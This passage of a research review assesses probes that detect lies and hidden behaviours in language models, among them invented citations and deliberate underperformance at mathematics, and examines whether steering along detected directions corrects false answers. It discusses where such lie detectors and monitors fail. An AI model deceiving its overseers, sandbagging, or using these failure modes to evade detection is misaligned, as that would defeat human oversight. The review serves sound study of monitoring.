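Cooney and colleagues suggested that reading more of the activations might help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tested this in *Telling FIBS* (2026) with four probes. The first two, a linear probe and an MLP, each read one token, with scores averaged over several layers. The third measures how activations vary together across tokens, and the fourth is a small transformer that attends across tokens and layers. They trained all four on about 153,000 conversations. About half contain a false statement, which usually contradicts something earlier in the text.

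The researchers tested the probes on the seven hidden behaviours from the AI Security Institute and one of their own. After each reply, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the probe's score for "no" from its score for "yes". For a linear probe, the difference is $w \cdot (x_{\text{yes}} - x_{\text{no}})$, which has the same form as the decision rule in Contrast-Consistent Search. Subtracting cancels anything that raises both scores equally, such as deception being the topic of the conversation.

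| Hidden behaviour (AUROC) | Linear | MLP | Covariance | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Underperforms at mathematics | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Median of all eight | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The medians differ by at most 0.02, and no design is consistently best. Comparing the model's own probabilities for admitting and denying the lie worked just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91, and required no trained probe. At a threshold allowing 2% false alarms, the transformer caught a median of only 40% of the lies, and the probability comparison caught 39%.

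The linear probe scored 0.90, well above the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues reported for their probes. The larger training set may explain part of the difference, but the scoring method and the choice of honest replies changed too. Hollinsworth and colleagues also removed honest denials that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged, which may have made their test easier.

Larger probes did help on another task, in which the researchers used a hint to change a model's answers to multiple-choice questions it had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The covariance probe and the transformer consistently beat the linear probe and the MLP. Since the MLP didn't show the same gain, access to more tokens probably mattered more than a curved boundary. On false answers about politically sensitive subjects in China, all four probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

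### Training data, question or classifier?

Training data made the largest difference in these studies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* gives the clearest comparison, testing several probes on Mistral-Small-24B. A logistic regression on the hidden state after a follow-up question averaged 0.41 across four kinds of lie and two layers when trained on a general set of deceptive replies. The same kind of probe averaged 0.93 when trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. Changing the classifier had a far smaller effect. Without the follow-up question, the averages were 0.47 for ordinary logistic regression, 0.42 for a probe that also uses products of activations, and 0.48 for a version of the two-dimensional truth subspace.

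The 0.93 overstates what a deployed probe could achieve, because a probe trained and tested on one dataset can use cues specific to that dataset. Still, the result shows that a linear classifier can separate these replies when it is trained on similar data.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, varied the training of Apollo's probe in more detail. They trained 2,000 logistic regressions on Gemma-2-9B and measured how much each choice contributed to the variation in AUROC. The pair of honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on the options tested. The researchers tried many instruction pairs but only three layers on Gemma, and they didn't vary the classifier.

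Across ten datasets, the original instruction pair averaged 0.689 and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but those pairs were chosen using the test results. Training on more varied instructions doesn't guarantee an improvement. When Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo's probe on the more varied instructions from this work, its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

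The wording of the follow-up question made little difference. Cooney and colleagues got a median of 0.82 when they asked whether the model had lied, and 0.79 when they asked whether it had been honest or truthful. Asking a follow-up question at all may matter more, since Did-You-Lie succeeded on the prompted gender secret, where Apollo's probe failed. But the two probes also had different training data, so the question may not be the cause of the different results.

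Better training data can also improve a probe even when it doesn't resemble the test. In the role-play test from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, where the same character gives true and false answers, Apollo's probe scored 0.438 and Did-You-Lie 0.328 on Llama-3.3-70B, so both ranked most pairs of true and false answers in the wrong order. A logistic regression trained on simple facts scored 0.976. Its training data included questions where the instructions required a wrong answer, so following instructions did not always mean telling the truth.

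## Whether the detected direction can correct the answer

The probes described so far only flag false answers. Many researchers hope to correct those answers too by steering, which adds the detected direction to the hidden states while the model writes. The results are mixed, and how well a direction detects errors has been a poor guide to how well it corrects them. If steering worked reliably, that would be a good reason to prefer it to plain probes.

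### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, made the best-known early attempt. They trained a separate linear probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs built from the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3% of the validation answers correctly. The method keeps the most accurate heads and, at every token the model writes, changes each one's output from $x$ to

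$$x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's truthful direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. An $\alpha$ of 5 shifts each chosen head's output by five of that head's own standard deviations.

Shifting activations along the detected direction raised truthfulness on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Gains on three other datasets were smaller. Stronger shifts made the answers more truthful but less helpful. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

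Li and colleagues wanted to close a 40-point gap between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's own answers, which they took as a sign that the model contains information its answers don't reflect. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the probe classifies a supplied answer, where guessing scores about 50%, while the model has to generate one. Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from wording, because true answers on TruthfulQA start with a negation far more often than false ones.

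### Seven models and no corrections

Roy, Misra and colleagues (*Detection Without Correction*, 2026) tested both detection and correction in the same seven models, which had 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 TriviaQA questions. They trained logistic regression probes on hidden states from just before the answer and from its first few tokens. For steering, they took the difference between the mean hidden states for right and wrong answers at the best probe's layer. They added it only to the hidden state just before the answer, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations.

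Not one wrong answer became right, at any strength or in any model. Detection was modest too:

| Model | Answers correct (%) | Probe AUROC | Output confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13.2 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 29.3 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
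| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Output confidence, the average probability the model gave to its own words, beat the probe in the five largest models. (The widest gap is 0.157 in the paper's text but 0.101 in its table.) Confidence had an advantage because it covered the whole answer, while the probe used only the beginning. Unlike confidence, a probe can flag a question before the model writes anything, but at that point its AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.630.

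A correction rate of exactly zero is hard to believe. The accuracy figures imply about 2,400 wrong answers, so testing six steering strengths would give more than 14,000 attempts at correction. A right answer is sometimes nearly as likely as the wrong one the model gives, as Armstrong and colleagues showed by sampling five answers per TriviaQA question. Steering strong enough to change answers should therefore have produced a right one occasionally, whatever the direction. Roy and colleagues also report no corrections when the model sampled its answers, although sampling alone can turn a wrong answer into a right one. They don't report how often steering changed an answer at all, or what a random direction did, so the intervention may have had no effect.

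Their side experiments are more useful for comparing detectors. On these self-written answers, with ordinary right-or-wrong labels, an MLP raised AUROC by only 0.5% to 1.2% over logistic regression. Bhandari and colleagues had found a gap of 0.05 to 0.10 when they added "True" or "False".

### Missed hazards in patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct errors in medical triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent help. Physicians had labelled 144 cases as hazardous and 256 as harmless. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct flagged only 65 of the hazardous cases, yet logistic regression on its hidden states separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.982.

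The researchers steered the model with the difference in means between the 65 hazards it caught and the 79 it missed, scaled to length 1. They added this vector to the last token's hidden state at layer 23 while the model wrote its response. They call it a truthfulness separator vector, but it isn't the one Park and colleagues trained.

| Strength | Direction | Missed hazards fixed (of 79) | Caught hazards lost (of 65) |
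|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difference in means | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | Random | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | Random | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | Difference in means | 19 | 4 |

At strength 1, steering did no better than a random direction. At strength 5, steering along the difference in means gained 10 more hazards than it lost, while the random direction lost 6 more than it gained, so the choice of direction mattered. Even at strength 10, steering left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected, and the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength.

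Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but fails to act on it. The probe's score doesn't establish that much. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that knew only where each case came from would have an AUROC of

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{132}{144}+\tfrac{188}{256}\right)\approx 0.83$$

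The probe also scored 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, so topic and wording probably account for much of its success.

The count of missed hazards is also doubtful. Responses that flagged a hazard were identified with a list of keywords, which missed responses such as advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list, the number of hazards flagged by the unsteered model rose from 65 to 105. The model had therefore probably flagged about half of the 79 "missed" hazards in words the first list didn't cover, and steering with a direction computed from them may partly change how the model words its advice.

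Another experiment in the study used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through thousands of labelled medical concepts. Changing the concepts related to each hazard corrected 17 of the 85 hazards the model had missed, but made it miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29, so without this control the 17 corrections could have looked like a partial success.

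### An effect in both directions

Lee and colleagues found that steering can improve Qwen2.5-7B's score on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. They added multiples of the difference in means to hidden states at layer 18 and measured how often the model gave the true option the highest probability. Moving the states away from the hallucinated average raised the score, and moving them towards it lowered the score. The highest and lowest scores differed by 0.058, and all ten random directions gave scores between them, from 0.321 to 0.342.

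The logistic regression weights hardly steered the model, with scores between 0.325 and 0.330. They corrected answers less well than the difference in means, even though they had detected false answers much better on the same model and dataset (0.943 against 0.815).

The effect is small, and Lee and colleagues call the test a pilot because it covers one model and one dataset. The swing includes the harm from steering the wrong way, so the improvement over the unsteered model must be smaller. The paper is inconsistent about the sign of the direction. It defines the direction as pointing from true answers to false ones, but in its steering formula a positive multiple of that direction is a move away from falsehood. The researchers presumably reversed the sign for this test. If they didn't, moving towards the false average made the model more truthful.

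The three tests define success very differently:

| Study | Where the direction is added | What counts as success | Random directions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | One token, before the answer | The model writes the right answer | None reported | No corrections |
| Basu and colleagues | Last token, during the response | The response contains a keyword for urgent action | At strengths 1 and 5 | 5 to 19 of 79 fixed |
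| Lee and colleagues | Layer 18 | The true option becomes the most probable | Ten | Swing of 0.058 |

Multiple choice is the easiest of these tests to influence, because the true answer is already provided and the model only has to assign it a higher probability than the false ones. A direction computed from TruthfulQA answers could also raise the score by making denials more probable, since denials are often right on this benchmark. On TriviaQA, the model has to recall a particular name or date, which it may never have learned.

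### A scholar from 1500

Steering adds a direction to see what changes, but researchers can also remove one to find out whether the model relies on it. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, did this with Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models playing a European scholar living in 1500. In the role, the models called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, up from 3% to 6% normally, and the truth probes also shifted towards "true".

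Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If the shift along those directions had caused the new answers, removing them should have brought back most of the old answers. A probe at the token where the answer appears correlated closely with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect.

Ghosh is fairly confident about the persona's effect but less confident about the mechanism. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and the model may store the same information in other forms that remain after the removal. Still, the simplest explanation is that the persona changes both the probe's reading and the answer, without either causing the other.

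### Prediction without causation

The formulas for detection and steering explain how they can come apart. Let $\delta$ again be the difference in means and $\Sigma$ the within-class covariance. How well a direction $v$ detects errors depends on the gap between the classes along it, relative to their spread:

$$d = \frac{|v\cdot\delta|}{\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}$$

Now let $g$ be the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer, which describes how that preference responds to a small change in each entry of the hidden state. Adding $\lambda v$ changes the preference by approximately

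$$\lambda\, g\cdot v$$

The class averages appear only in the first formula and the gradient $g$ only in the second. If later layers don't use some entry of the hidden state, $g$ is zero there, but a probe can still use that entry if its value differs between true and false answers.

Good detectors often rely on such entries. In the earlier two-entry example, the best linear probe scored each item by $x_1 - 0.9x_2$, using $x_2$ only to cancel noise. Suppose the model's later layers use $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$. A step of length 1 along the difference in means changes $x_1$ by 1, but a step of the same length along the probe's weights changes it by only 0.74. With thousands of entries, the noise-cancelling weights can account for most of the step's length.

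Experiments support this account. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports that in 59 of 60 combinations tested for truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probing direction was. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to the directions with the largest effect on later computation. This substantially improved steering and reduced the probes' median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

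A weak probe is a particularly poor basis for steering. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes directions that predict when a model will abandon its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, while removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but most of the probes in Roy and colleagues' study also scored below 0.71.

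A direction can also predict an error without containing the correct answer. Steering adds the same vector to every hidden state, so it can't supply "Canberra" for one question and "Ottawa" for the next. It can only make the model rely more on what it has stored, or make it decline to answer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steering towards "unknown" on questions about obscure subjects turned errors into refusals far more readily when the model was uncertain than when it was confident.

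Moving a model's activations along some probe directions can change its answer. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* describes linear probes that predict a model's final answer before it writes any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. Steering along those directions flipped the answer in more than half of cases, significantly more often than steering along perpendicular directions. However, these probes predict which answer the model will give, not whether that answer is correct.

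Flipping answers is useful only with a good detector to choose which ones to flip. Suppose a model gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and steering flips half of the answers it is applied to. Steering every answer would lower accuracy to 50%. If a detector flagged 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, steering only the flagged answers would raise accuracy to 84%.

### Judging a steering method as a detector

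Park and colleagues' vector only has to separate finished true answers from finished false ones. The vectors in these experiments are meant to correct answers, so they have to move false answers towards the truth and leave true ones unchanged. Park and colleagues' method therefore can't be judged by Basu and colleagues' modest results, despite the shared name, or by the gains from Inference-Time Intervention.

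Successful steering is also weak evidence that a detector tracks truth. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text steered the model strongly, though it classified truth poorly. Lee and colleagues cite their steering test as evidence that the signal they detect is not an artefact of style, but a model may respond to a direction because it makes an answer sound more plausible. A detector therefore still needs testing on new answers that are plausible but false, or true but implausible.
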